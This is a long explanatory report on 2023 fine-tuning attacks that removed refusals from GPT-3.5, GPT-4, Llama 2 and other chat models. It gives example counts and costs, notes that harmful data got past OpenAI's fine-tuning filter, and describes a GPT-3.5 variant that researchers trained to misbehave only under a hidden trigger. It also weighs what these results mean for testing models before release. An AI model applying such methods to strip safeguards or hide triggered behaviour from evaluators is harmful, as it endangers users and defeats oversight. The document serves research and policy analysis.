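# Fine-tuning attacks on safety training in 2023 and the case against pre-release evaluation

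## Safety training, fine-tuning and the 2023 plans to test models before release

A fine-tuning attack is a short round of extra training that removes the safeguards a developer trained into a language model. In late 2023, several research groups used such attacks on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2. With few examples and little money, they removed most of the models' refusals to help with harmful requests. Developers, researchers and some legislators had spent that year planning for pre-release evaluation, which means testing a model before making it available in order to decide whether and how to release it. Critics cited the attacks to argue that testing a model as shipped reveals little about its safety once other people can modify it.

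### How a developer trains a model to refuse

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) based on the text so far, and it writes by choosing one token after another. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The smallest Llama 2 model has 7 billion weights and the largest has 70 billion. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it.

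Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. *Llama 2*, Meta's technical paper on the models (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), reports using 2 trillion tokens of text, and 1.7 million processor-hours for the largest model. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a great deal and will continue almost any text, but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse them. Meta removed some websites full of personal data but otherwise left the text unfiltered, partly so that people could use the model for tasks such as detecting hate speech. Touvron and colleagues therefore warned that Llama 2 needed significant safety tuning before deployment.

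To turn the base model into a chat model, Meta first had people write prompts together with good answers, 27,540 pairs in all, and trained the model to reproduce the answers. The standard formula for fitting a model to example answers is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where θ stands for the weights, D for the set of examples, x for a prompt, y for its answer, and y_t for the answer's t-th token. Training lowers L, which means that it makes the example answers more probable, token by token, whenever the model meets prompts like those in the set. Only the tokens of the answer count toward the sum. The formula has no term for whether an answer is harmless, so the procedure that teaches a model to refuse can equally teach it to comply, if the examples comply.

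The second stage was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compared two answers to the same prompt and marked the one they preferred. From more than a million such comparisons Meta trained a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer a score. In its basic form the quantity to minimize is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where r is the score, y_c the answer the annotator chose, y_r the one they rejected, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The expression is small when the chosen answer outscores the rejected one by a wide margin. Meta then trained the chat model to write answers that score well. In one variant the model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model picks the best, and further training reinforces that one. Because being helpful and being safe can pull in different directions, Meta built a reward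 model for each.

Both stages included safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Annotators wrote prompts designed to draw out unsafe answers about crime, hateful or self-destructive behavior, and medical, legal or financial matters, and then wrote safe replies. The model learned the pattern from a few thousand of these demonstrations, and Meta switched to human feedback to teach more nuanced responses. Finally, Meta put an instruction to behave responsibly in front of hard prompts, collected the safer answers that resulted, and trained the model to give them without the instruction.

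Meta also had more than 350 people red-team the models, that is, deliberately try to make them misbehave. Over several rounds, the number of prompts that drew a violating answer from the 7-billion-weight model fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per tester per hour. On ToxiGen, an automatic test for hateful language about social groups, 24.6% of the largest base model's outputs were toxic, compared with 0.01% for the chat version. Touvron and colleagues acknowledged that the prompts used for their safety ratings covered only part of real use and that the content standards probably favored Meta's own models.

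Meta also trained six variants of Llama 2 with amounts of safety data ranging from none to about 100,000 samples, and kept the helpfulness data fixed at about 900,000. As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose steeply and the average helpfulness score stayed level. This suggests that safety training of this kind mostly changes what a model will write and leaves its general abilities unchanged. Touvron and colleagues said they had tried to reduce any abilities the models might offer for terrorism or cybercrime, but a low rate of unsafe answers cannot show whether training removed an ability or only stopped the model from using it.

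### Fine-tuning, and why it became cheap

Fine-tuning means further training an already trained model on a small set of examples, which changes its weights. Everything Meta did after pretraining was fine-tuning in this sense. Businesses also fine-tune models, for example to make them always answer in German or write in the company's tone. Fine-tuning needs little data because the model can already write, and the examples only have to change how it responds.

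Fine-tuning can still need a lot of hardware, because ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight and the computer must keep several extra numbers in memory for each one. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021, avoids most of this extra memory use. A model's weights are stored in large tables, or matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix W and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA in place of W, and training adjusts only B and A. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. If B has 4,000 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,000 columns, together they hold 64,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. (The "rank" is the narrow dimension, here 8.) The computer still has to run the full model, but the extra memory for training shrinks with the count of adjustable numbers, so a job that once needed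 a cluster may fit on one or a few processors. The result is a small file that anyone with the original weights can add to their own copy.

### Llama 2 in July, GPT-3.5 in August

In July 2023 Meta released the weights of Llama 2 for research and commercial use, which helped put fine-tuning of strong chat models within reach of the public. It published base and chat versions in three sizes, with a license and a policy prohibiting unlawful and certain other uses. Touvron and colleagues argued that open release would let more people find and fix problems, and would spare others the cost of pretraining. In a small instance of pre-release evaluation, Meta held back a fourth size, with 34 billion weights, because it had not had time to red-team it sufficiently.

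On August 22, 2023, OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then powered many applications, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI now lets users fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo for specific tasks*. In its announcement, *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, OpenAI said it planned to offer the same for GPT-4 that fall. Customers of this hosted fine-tuning service upload examples, and OpenAI trains the modified model and keeps it on its own machines. OpenAI gave a price of $2.40 for a sample job of three passes over 100,000 tokens.

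A developer has much more control over fine-tuning on its own systems than over fine-tuning of a model that people can download. Someone who downloads Llama 2 can train it on a private machine with examples that Meta never sees, and can keep using the result whatever Meta later decides. OpenAI's customers never receive the weights. Their training examples pass through OpenAI's systems, and the company said it screened them with two automated filters, one built on GPT-4, to preserve the original model's safety features. OpenAI can also cut off a customer or retire a model. In the same announcement, it confirmed that it would turn off its original GPT-3 base models on January 4, 2024.

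### What testing before release was meant to do

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023), published in May 2023 by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, was the most systematic account of what developers should test for. It dealt with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Shevlane and colleagues divided the tests into two kinds. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure what a model can do in nine areas, including offensive hacking, help with acquiring weapons, and manipulation of people. Alignment evaluations measure what a model is inclined to do with its abilities. Refusals fall under alignment, since these evaluations include checking whether the model resists malicious users who try to get at its dangerous capabilities.

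Shevlane and colleagues also proposed a rule for combining the results. Developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful ends itself. To release such a model, a developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance, from alignment evaluations, that the model behaves as intended. Good behavior in testing can therefore be part of the case for releasing a model with dangerous abilities, but that part holds only as long as the good behavior lasts. They called evaluation necessary but insufficient, and listed misplaced trust in test results as one of its risks.

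Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea into a proposal for regulation. Several of its 24 authors had worked on the earlier paper. It covered what it called frontier models, highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Developers would assess the risks before deployment, outside experts would check the work, and the findings would determine the terms of release. The proposal sketched four outcomes. A model very unlikely to pose severe risks, even after substantial later enhancement, would need no special restrictions. If the assessment left real doubt, for instance because new fine-tuning methods might bring out abilities the testers had not found, the developer might keep the weights from high-risk parties and monitor the model closely for a period such as 12 months.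 A model dangerous in some uses could be released with safeguards, including limits on fine-tuning. If the developer could not contain a severe risk, it should not deploy the model and should consider deleting it.

The paper thus discussed fine-tuning before anyone published the attacks on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, though mainly as a way for a model to gain abilities. It recommended that developers repeat a lighter version of the assessment after release, perhaps every three months, and be able to pull a model back quickly. It therefore also recommended that developers not publish a frontier model's weights until doing so appears sufficiently safe. One of its examples was Meta's first LLaMA model. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted copies on several websites.

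Anderljung and colleagues considered enforcing such standards by requiring a government license to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps another to develop one. They compared the deployment license to the rule that a company may sell a drug only after proper testing. They did not recommend licenses for the models that existed at the time, for which the burden might outweigh the risk.

Two US senators, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, went further on September 8, when they announced a framework for legislation (Inside Global Tech, 2023). The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and proposals, would require companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models to register with an independent oversight body. It gives GPT-4, which was already on the market, as its example. To hold a license, a company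 would have to maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The framework is short on detail and mentions neither fine-tuning nor released weights.

Four days later Blumenthal chaired a hearing on it. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, supported licensing and compared it to a driver's license. According to the printed record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), he said a company could not offer a model "until you pass through that gate." William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the senators that the genie was already out of the bottle, since many of the underlying models were open to all. Dally was arguing that no country or company controls a chokepoint in AI development. His remark also points to a difficulty with Smith's gate, because a model may keep changing after passing through it.

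### Which version a test describes

All of these plans call for tests of "a model," but in 2023 it was becoming less clear what that meant. Meta had published two versions of the largest Llama 2, a chat version that refuses many harmful requests and a base version without safety training, and the results of an evaluation depended on which one was tested. Shevlane and colleagues cautioned that tests run at the end of a long development process will probably reveal little about the base model, especially if the developer has fine-tuned it for safety. They also wanted developers to test their own risky updates before launching them.

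Customers and downloaders also change the model. Each one who fine-tunes it produces a modified version, whose weights differ from those of the shipped model, the exact version that the developer tested and released. Suppose a developer measures the shipped model's refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that it declines, and finds it close to 100%. That figure describes the model with its shipped weights. Whether it is informative about a modified version depends on how much training it takes to turn one into the other, and on how much of the safety training remains afterward.

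## Experiments on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service

Between October and December 2023, three research groups used OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning service to measure how much of the safety training in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 remained after fine-tuning. Each group sent harmful requests to the released model, fine-tuned it, then sent the same requests to the modified versions.

### GPT-3.5 and the smallest Llama 2

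The October study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), is the most detailed. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and, for comparison, the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2. They based their test on OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies, which list what customers may not do with the models. They sorted these prohibited uses into 11 categories, such as malware, fraud, physical harm and violations of privacy, and collected 30 harmful requests for each, 330 in all. They left out a few prohibited uses, including medical diagnosis and high-risk government decisions, because OpenAI's models already complied with most such requests before fine-tuning.

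GPT-4 received the usage policy, the request and the answer, and graded each answer on a scale from 1 to 5. An answer scores 1 if the tested model declines or changes the subject, and 5 if it fully carries out the request. An answer that contains prohibited material but does not give the user what they asked for scores 4. The harmfulness rate is the share of requests whose answers score 5, so it counts only full compliance.

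Since the judge was itself a language model, four of the authors graded 400 answers by hand and compared their scores with GPT-4's. They used Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two judges:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the judges agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, so a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.54 on the five-point scale, which is moderate, and 0.79 when the scale was reduced to harmful or not harmful. The judge was therefore good enough to detect large changes, but a difference of a few percentage points between two models means little. The simplified check also used a cutoff score of 3, while the harmfulness rate counts only 5s.

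Qi and colleagues used three kinds of training data. The openly harmful examples paired harmful requests with answers that complied. The implicitly harmful examples contained no harmful material, but the researchers wrote them to weaken the model's refusals. The benign data came from three public datasets that developers commonly use. Alpaca and Dolly are large collections of everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct teaches a model to discuss images. The table gives the harmfulness rates before and after training.

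| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before | Llama-2-7b-Chat, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| 10 implicitly harmful examples (highest rate reached) | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 72.1% |
| Alpaca (benign) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (benign) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
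| LLaVA-Instruct (benign) | not tested | not tested | 0% | 18.8% |

The "before" figures for the same model differ because each dataset had its own system prompt. Qi and colleagues used that prompt both before and after fine-tuning, so the change within a row reflects the fine-tuning alone.

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on ten openly harmful examples raised its number of fully harmful answers from 6 to 293 out of 330. The training cost less than $0.20, and using ten times as many examples added only three percentage points. Llama 2 needed somewhat more examples, with a rate of 50% after 10 and about 80% after either 50 or 100. None of the test requests appeared in the training data, so the models had learned to answer harmful requests in general rather than just memorizing particular answers. Since so few examples could undo the developers' much larger effort, Qi and colleagues concluded that safety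 training makes relatively superficial changes to a model. Neither the openly nor the implicitly harmful data triggered the safeguards OpenAI had in place at the time. The researchers told OpenAI about their results before publishing them.

The researchers repeated part of the test on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions, and counted an answer as harmful if it contained none of a list of standard refusal phrases. After training on the 100 openly harmful examples, the share of answers counted as harmful rose from 0.4% to 85.0% for GPT-3.5 and from 0% to 95.6% for Llama 2. The main result therefore does not depend on the researchers' own requests or on GPT-4's judgment.

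The result for harmless data is less stable. After training on Alpaca, Llama 2 reached 16.1% on Qi and colleagues' own test but only 5.2% on AdvBench. The damage also varied by category, with malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning consistently among the worst affected. With longer training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% to 23.0%, probably, according to Qi and colleagues, because too much training on one dataset also made the model worse at answering. They offered two possible reasons why harmless data weakens refusals. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns something new tends to lose some of what it learned before. The other is that a dataset made up entirely of helpful answers may push the model toward helpfulness at the expense of caution.

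Someone who wants to misuse a model needs it to stay capable as well as compliant. On MT-Bench, which rates a model's general usefulness as an assistant from 1 to 10, GPT-3.5 fell from 8.00 to 7.46 after fine-tuning on the 100 openly harmful examples, still well above the largest Llama 2 chat model's 6.86. Fine-tuning on the implicitly harmful examples and on Alpaca lowered the score more, to 6.62 and 6.68 respectively, about level with the middle-sized Llama 2. Qi and colleagues also produced a version of GPT-3.5 with a hidden modification. Its harmfulness rate on the 330 requests was 4.2% when they were presented in the ordinary way and 63.3% under a condition known only to whoever had trained it. A standard test can therefore miss the change even when someone runs it on the modified version.

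### GPT-4

*Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, November 2023) found that GPT-4's safety training, which used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), held up no better than that of the less capable GPT-3.5. The researchers, from the University of Illinois and Stanford, had access to GPT-4 fine-tuning as part of a red-teaming effort with OpenAI. They trained the model on 340 harmful examples and tested it on 59 requests that violated OpenAI's terms of service.

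One author generated the answers and another, rather than a model, graded them blind as fully harmful, partially harmful (the answer complied but also discouraged the user) or not harmful. Fully and partially harmful answers both counted as successes, a looser standard than the harmfulness rate used by Qi and colleagues. The shipped GPT-4 complied with 4 of the 59 requests (6.8%), and the modified version complied with 56 (94.9%). Three of the four requests that the shipped model answered were borderline, such as one for a text promoting gambling. Because the test was small, the 95% confidence interval for the modified version's rate on similar requests runs from about 86% to 98%, but this uncertainty is small compared with the increase of 88 percentage points. A more important limitation is that the test requests came from the same pool as the training requests, so the experiment is weaker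 evidence about unfamiliar subjects.

Zhan and colleagues also tried 16 more demanding requests. The modified GPT-4 answered 10 of them directly, and they got answers to the other six with some further effort, which did not work on the released model. They also varied the amount of training data. With about 30 examples, nearly every test request still drew a harmful answer, though more of the answers were only partially harmful.

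The modified GPT-4 lost little of its general ability. It scored 81.3% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, against 82.0% for the original. It scored 35% against 37% on school mathematics problems, and 82.1% against 85.1% on a common-sense reasoning test. The released GPT-3.5 scored 69.0% on MMLU and 54.9% on the common-sense test, so a modified GPT-4 was much more useful to an attacker than the older model.

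Zhan and colleagues estimated the total cost at under $245. Preparing the examples accounted for about $180, most of it for people's time. OpenAI had no public price for fine-tuning GPT-4, so the researchers multiplied the GPT-3.5 price by 30, the ratio between the two models' prices in ordinary use, which gave about $63. Even if that estimate were several times too low, an individual could still afford the total.

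### The same service a month later

Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) published a third set of experiments in December, in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*. (An API is an interface through which a customer's software uses a model.) The group, led from the research organization FAR AI, tested modified versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the 520 AdvBench requests and scored the responses with the GPT-4 judge and five-point scale from Qi and colleagues.

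By this time OpenAI was screening training data for GPT-4 more strictly. Its filter rejected the main experiment's two openly harmful datasets, which had 10 and 100 examples. OpenAI accepted the same datasets for GPT-3.5, and fine-tuning on them raised that model's harmfulness rate to 89.6% and 91.9% respectively. Most of the group's other attacks on GPT-4 got past the filter.

Fine-tuning on benign data had erratic effects. GPT-4 went from 0.8% as shipped to 1.3% after training on 1,000 harmless examples, but to 71.2% after training on a different harmless set of only 100. A developer who checked only whether the data was harmless, or how much of it there was, could not have predicted which set would do the damage.

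Pelrine and colleagues also showed that a small amount of training can change a model's behavior on a single subject. Fifteen slanted examples raised the share of negative answers to questions about one politician from 5% to 30%, and 30 examples raised it to 100%. The version trained on 30 examples scored slightly higher on MMLU than the released model (83.0% against 82.2%), so a general test of ability would not have revealed the change.

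### Why the rates do not compare across studies

All three groups tested GPT-3.5 as OpenAI shipped it, and their figures for that one model are far apart.

| Study | Requests | What counts as harmful | GPT-3.5 before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | 330, from usage policies | GPT-4 gives the worst of five scores | 1.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | 520, AdvBench | No standard refusal phrase | 0.4% |
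| Zhan and colleagues | 59, against terms of service | A person finds it fully or partially harmful | 6.8% |
| Pelrine and colleagues, asked plainly | 520, AdvBench | GPT-4 gives the worst of five scores | 12.7% |
| Pelrine and colleagues, asked so as to draw out an answer | 520, AdvBench | GPT-4 gives the worst of five scores | 63.7% |

The last two rows differ only in how the testers asked the questions, which accounts for a gap of 51 percentage points. Pelrine and colleagues used the more insistent form for their main results, including the 71.2% for GPT-4. When they asked plainly, the same modified version of GPT-4 scored 37.3%. The rest of the spread in the table comes from the choice of requests, the judge and the standing instructions. Qi and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 as released, on their own 330 requests, ranged from 0% to 5.5% depending on the standing instructions.

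The results therefore don't show that GPT-3.5 was safer in October than in December, or that fine-tuning did less harm in the later study, where the rate rose only from 63.7% to 89.6%. The before-and-after comparison within each study is still valid, because only the model changed.

The wording of a request can also hide damage from fine-tuning. One version of GPT-4 that Pelrine and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless data had a harmfulness rate of 3.5% on plain requests and 80.8% with the other wording. For the shipped GPT-4, the rates were 0% and 0.8%. An evaluator who tried only plain requests would have missed that fine-tuning had removed most of the model's resistance to the other wording.

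### Willingness and usefulness

These experiments measured whether a model was willing to answer. They did not establish whether the answers were accurate or would have helped anyone do serious harm. In the terms of Shevlane and colleagues, they tested alignment and not dangerous capabilities.

Qi and colleagues came closest to judging quality, because they gave a 5 only to answers that carried out the request in full. They also reported that some of the harmful output was realistic, including working links to explicit websites. But they used GPT-4 to score the answers, and it can judge whether instructions look complete but not whether they would work. They described their assessment of harm as somewhat conceptual and said that judging its realism, practicality and magnitude would require experts in many fields. Zhan and colleagues counted an answer only if it offered information useful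 for the request, but they also did not report testing whether the information was correct or better than what a search engine would find. Both studies gave a fraudulent email the same weight as instructions for a weapon.

A modified model whose benchmark scores show that it kept nearly all of its general ability will probably answer a harmful question about as well as the released model would have if it had not refused, but how good those answers would be is still unknown. In one small experiment that did check facts, Pelrine and colleagues trained GPT-4 to give out email addresses and then asked for those of 20 AI researchers who were not in the training data. Ten of the answers were correct, but eight of those were easy to guess from the person's name and employer, which leaves only two clear cases of the model revealing something that its safety training had held back.

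Later work has shown more clearly that an answer can be harmless without being a refusal. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compared two automatic scorers, one for explicit refusal and one for unsafe content, on 91,090 answers to harmful requests. They conflicted on 9,653, or about 11%. In 92% of these conflicts, the model had not recognizably refused, but the unsafe-content scorer rated its answer as safe. A test that looks only for refusal phrases, like the one behind Qi and colleagues' AdvBench figures, counts all such answers as harmful. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents a software library for detecting and repairing safety losses after fine-tuning, warns that its test models' lower refusal rates are not evidence that the models had acquired new hazardous knowledge.

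### Accidental loss of safety since 2023

Unlike the attacks, the benign results concern people who fine-tune a model without intending to remove its refusals. Researchers have returned to these results repeatedly. Most of the later experiments use small models with released weights, because researchers can control the whole training process.

Several groups found the same kind of safety loss. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B became less safe after training on math problems, sentences labeled by sentiment, and code. At the National Research Council of Canada, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained small Llama and Mistral models on Alpaca and Dolly and tested them with 440 unsafe requests. Compliance rose substantially in every case. When they instead trained the Llama model on its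 own answers to the questions in the two datasets, the loss was much smaller, which suggests that unfamiliar content causes most of the loss and the fine-tuning process itself causes little.

The most severe of the recent results comes from *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), which started with models that complied with none of the harmful test requests. After training on 100 benign examples, the models complied with more than half of the requests, even when the researchers picked the examples that should have interfered least with safety training.

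Other studies found that benign fine-tuning did very little damage. Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Misalignment*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on general instructions and on legal, cybersecurity and engineering data, and attacked each version with prompts built to get past refusals. The attacks succeeded 18.8% of the time against the original model and between 20.0% and 21.7% of the time against the four modified versions. Openly harmful data raised the figure to 42.5% in one case and 61.7% in another. The paper describes the benign results as greater vulnerability, but increases of one to three points are hard to tell from noise. Fraser and colleagues, using a different model and test, found that identical training could produce a compliance rate of 73% or 82%, depending only on the random numbers used in the process. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*,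 found that ordinary benign data did comparatively modest damage to three current small models from the Llama and Qwen families, although some benign datasets weakened refusals considerably.

Studies disagree partly because they measure safety differently. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, a later study from the same Canadian institute, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on five benign datasets and tested them on 1,840 unsafe questions. On tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics and science questions, safety generally got worse early in training and then recovered. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they began, one 4-billion-parameter model ended safer, and only the smallest model became more harmful on average. Developers would normally keep the version from the end of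 training because it is the most accurate at the task. An experiment that stops early would therefore report a loss of safety that is absent from the version they keep.

Some of the apparent harm in that study came from errors by the automatic judge. Models trained to answer multiple-choice questions replied to unsafe requests with a single letter, and the judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that one scorer's harm ratings did not correspond to another's compliance ratings, so the choice of scorer could change the conclusion about the same model.

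Evidence from models published for actual use is rarer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 models specialized for medicine with their general-purpose counterparts. Seven of the specialized models violated safety rules less often than their counterparts, and the average difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The direction of the difference depended on who had specialized the model. One family of medical models was consistently safer than the originals and three others were less safe, so an average near zero can hide a loss of safety in the particular model a hospital chooses.

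Results from OpenAI's service were different by 2025. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a later and smaller OpenAI model, on the same Alpaca and Dolly data and found that it became safer on average, though results varied considerably between runs. When a fine-tuned version did answer a hateful request, its language was sometimes more toxic than anything the original had produced. The service's log recorded a check of each new model against OpenAI's usage policies before the customer could use it. Because OpenAI does not disclose what else it does during or after training, Fraser and colleagues could not separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the company's safeguards.

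## Experiments on the released weights of Llama 2

Because Meta had released Llama 2's weights, it could not screen other people's fine-tuning data as OpenAI did. Three papers from October 2023, two of them by overlapping teams, measured how much of the model's safety training remained after fine-tuning.

### Eight chat models and 100 examples

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight chat models from five developers: Meta, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Baichuan and the Large Model Systems Organization. Each model was trained on 100 harmful examples, which took no more than one hour of graphics processor (GPU) time.

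The researchers then asked 200 harmful questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, three subjects they had kept out of the training data. A filter picked out recognizable refusals and people read the remaining answers, because some models opened with a refusal and then answered. The ability score in the table is the average of six standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, other languages, reading and common sense.

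| Model | Safety examples used by the developer | Unsafe answers, before | Unsafe answers, after | Ability, before | Ability, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 100,000 | 0% | 98.5% | 47.2 | 47.3 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 100,000 | 0% | 99.5% | 55.8 | 55.1 |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | unknown | 25.5% | 99.0% | 35.0 | 35.6 |
| InternLM 7B Chat | 70,000 | 14.0% | 99.0% | 46.2 | 48.8 |
| Baichuan 2 7B Chat | 200,000 | 18.0% | 98.0% | 49.1 | 48.4 |
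| Baichuan 2 13B Chat | 200,000 | 19.0% | 99.5% | 57.1 | 57.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 125,000 | 18.0% | 99.5% | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| Vicuna 13B | 125,000 | 8.0% | 98.5% | 55.1 | 55.0 |

The Llama 2 models were the safest of the eight before the attack and no safer than the others after it. Average ability fell by one point at most, and in four models it rose slightly. Scores on single tests changed more. The smaller Baichuan model, for example, lost six points on common sense and gained eight on reasoning. Yang and colleagues suggested that safety training might have been holding back some abilities, but changes in both directions look at least as much like noise.

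They also varied the amount of fine-tuning data for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. After training on 50 examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 93% of the 200 questions. After training on 500, it gave unsafe answers to all of them but was somewhat less useful. Two annotators judged 76% of the answers from the version trained on 100 examples to be extremely harmful and another 18% very harmful.

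The effect extended to other languages and longer conversations, although the training data consisted of single exchanges in English. When the researchers translated the questions, Llama 2's rate of unsafe answers rose from 19.5% to 98.5% in Chinese and from 19.0% to 92.5% in French. The starting rates also show that Meta's safety training had worked less well outside English. In 28 of 30 longer conversations, the modified model still gave unsafe answers in the second round.

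### The 70-billion-weight model

Yang and colleagues lacked the hardware to fine-tune the largest Llama 2 model. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned all three sizes with low-rank adaptation, which required only one GPU. They spent less than $200, including GPU rental.

To test the result, they built RefusalBench, a set of 783 harmful requests in seven categories. The original 70-billion-parameter chat model refused 744 of them (95%), and the modified version refused 5 (0.6%). The modified version also refused 5 of the 520 requests in AdvBench. Its score rose from 0.62 to 0.63 on the MMLU knowledge exam and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, a common-sense test. These gains are so small that they show only that the training did no measurable damage.

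These figures come from a 2024 revision of the paper. The revision also adds Mixtral, a newer model with released weights from the French company Mistral. Mixtral's MMLU score fell from 0.683 to 0.676 after the same kind of training. Lermen and colleagues withheld the modified weights, the training data and the exact method so that others could not easily repeat the work. They considered the risk from their own model low, partly because other people had already published versions of Llama 2 that answered most harmful requests. Most of those developers had trained the base model to follow instructions without teaching it to refuse.

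### BadLlama

In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter chat model, also for less than $200, although they did not use low-rank adaptation or any similar method to cut costs. The refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 99.03% to 2.11%. When each model had three tries at every request, the modified version refused none, while the original still refused 98.65%.

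This team relied more on human judgment and had three contractors read the answers to RefusalBench without knowing which model had written them. The contractors disagreed about what counted as a refusal in only 3% of cases. The modified model complied with 99.5% of the requests in most categories; the exception was hate speech, at 90%. The contractors also read answers from WizardLM-uncensored, a version of Llama 2 that another developer had already published without safeguards. It complied with 60% to 80% of requests, depending on the category.

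Instead of refusing a request, a model can also answer a slightly different one. Gade and colleagues called this a deflection. To detect this, they had one evaluator score each answer as unhelpful (0), moderately helpful (0.5) or very helpful (1). The modified model's averages were between 0.5 and 1, so a compliance rate near 100% overstates how helpful its answers were. It did slightly worse than the original model on most of eight general benchmarks.

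Gade and colleagues estimate that, at $1.50 per GPU-hour, pretraining the 13-billion-weight model would have cost Meta about $553,000, more than 2,700 times what they spent. By July 2024, removing safety training cost much less. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports doing it to the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

### What the refusal counts measure

Lermen and colleagues counted refusals by searching the answers for stock phrases. In October 2023, they reported that the unmodified 70-billion-parameter model refused 618 of the 783 requests (79%), but their revised paper gives 744 (95%). Meta's model had not changed, so the difference must come from how the researchers ran the test or recognized a refusal. The count for the modified model is more reliable, because a person read all 783 answers for the first version of the paper and found only one refusal that the search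 had missed, which raised the total from 3 to 4. Refusals fell sharply in both versions, but the starting rate is uncertain by 16 percentage points.

The requests were largely synthetic. The researchers wrote a limited number by hand and had GPT-4 produce about ten variations on each, so RefusalBench contains far fewer than 783 independent tests. AdvBench is repetitive too, with 24 of its 520 requests asking for nearly the same thing. Neither set shows what people who want to misuse a model would ask it, or how they would follow up on a poor first answer.

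The headline numbers are also a less certain guide to performance on unfamiliar subjects. For the revision, Lermen and colleagues added 103 requests about copyright, a subject missing from their training data. The overall refusal rate rose to 1.9%, or about 12 refusals among those 103 requests, compared with 5 among the other 783. Yang and colleagues found that their attack worked almost as well on subjects they had held out of training, though their test questions came from the same process as their training questions.

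The three papers, like the experiments on OpenAI's models, did not test whether the answers would help anyone cause real-world harm. The 2024 revision by Lermen and colleagues describes the misuse risk from models of the time as limited. The capabilities exposed by removing refusals depend on the underlying model. In tests on Llama 3, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organization FAR AI, found that the dangerous capabilities available once refusals were removed increased with model size.

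### Why so little training removes so much

Meta used about 100,000 safety examples, and Yang and colleagues undid their effect with 100. Part of the reason for this difference is that safety training is the harder task. It has to teach a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones across many subjects, and to keep answering the harmless ones. Removing the refusals only requires getting the model to answer, which it learned to do in its earlier training.

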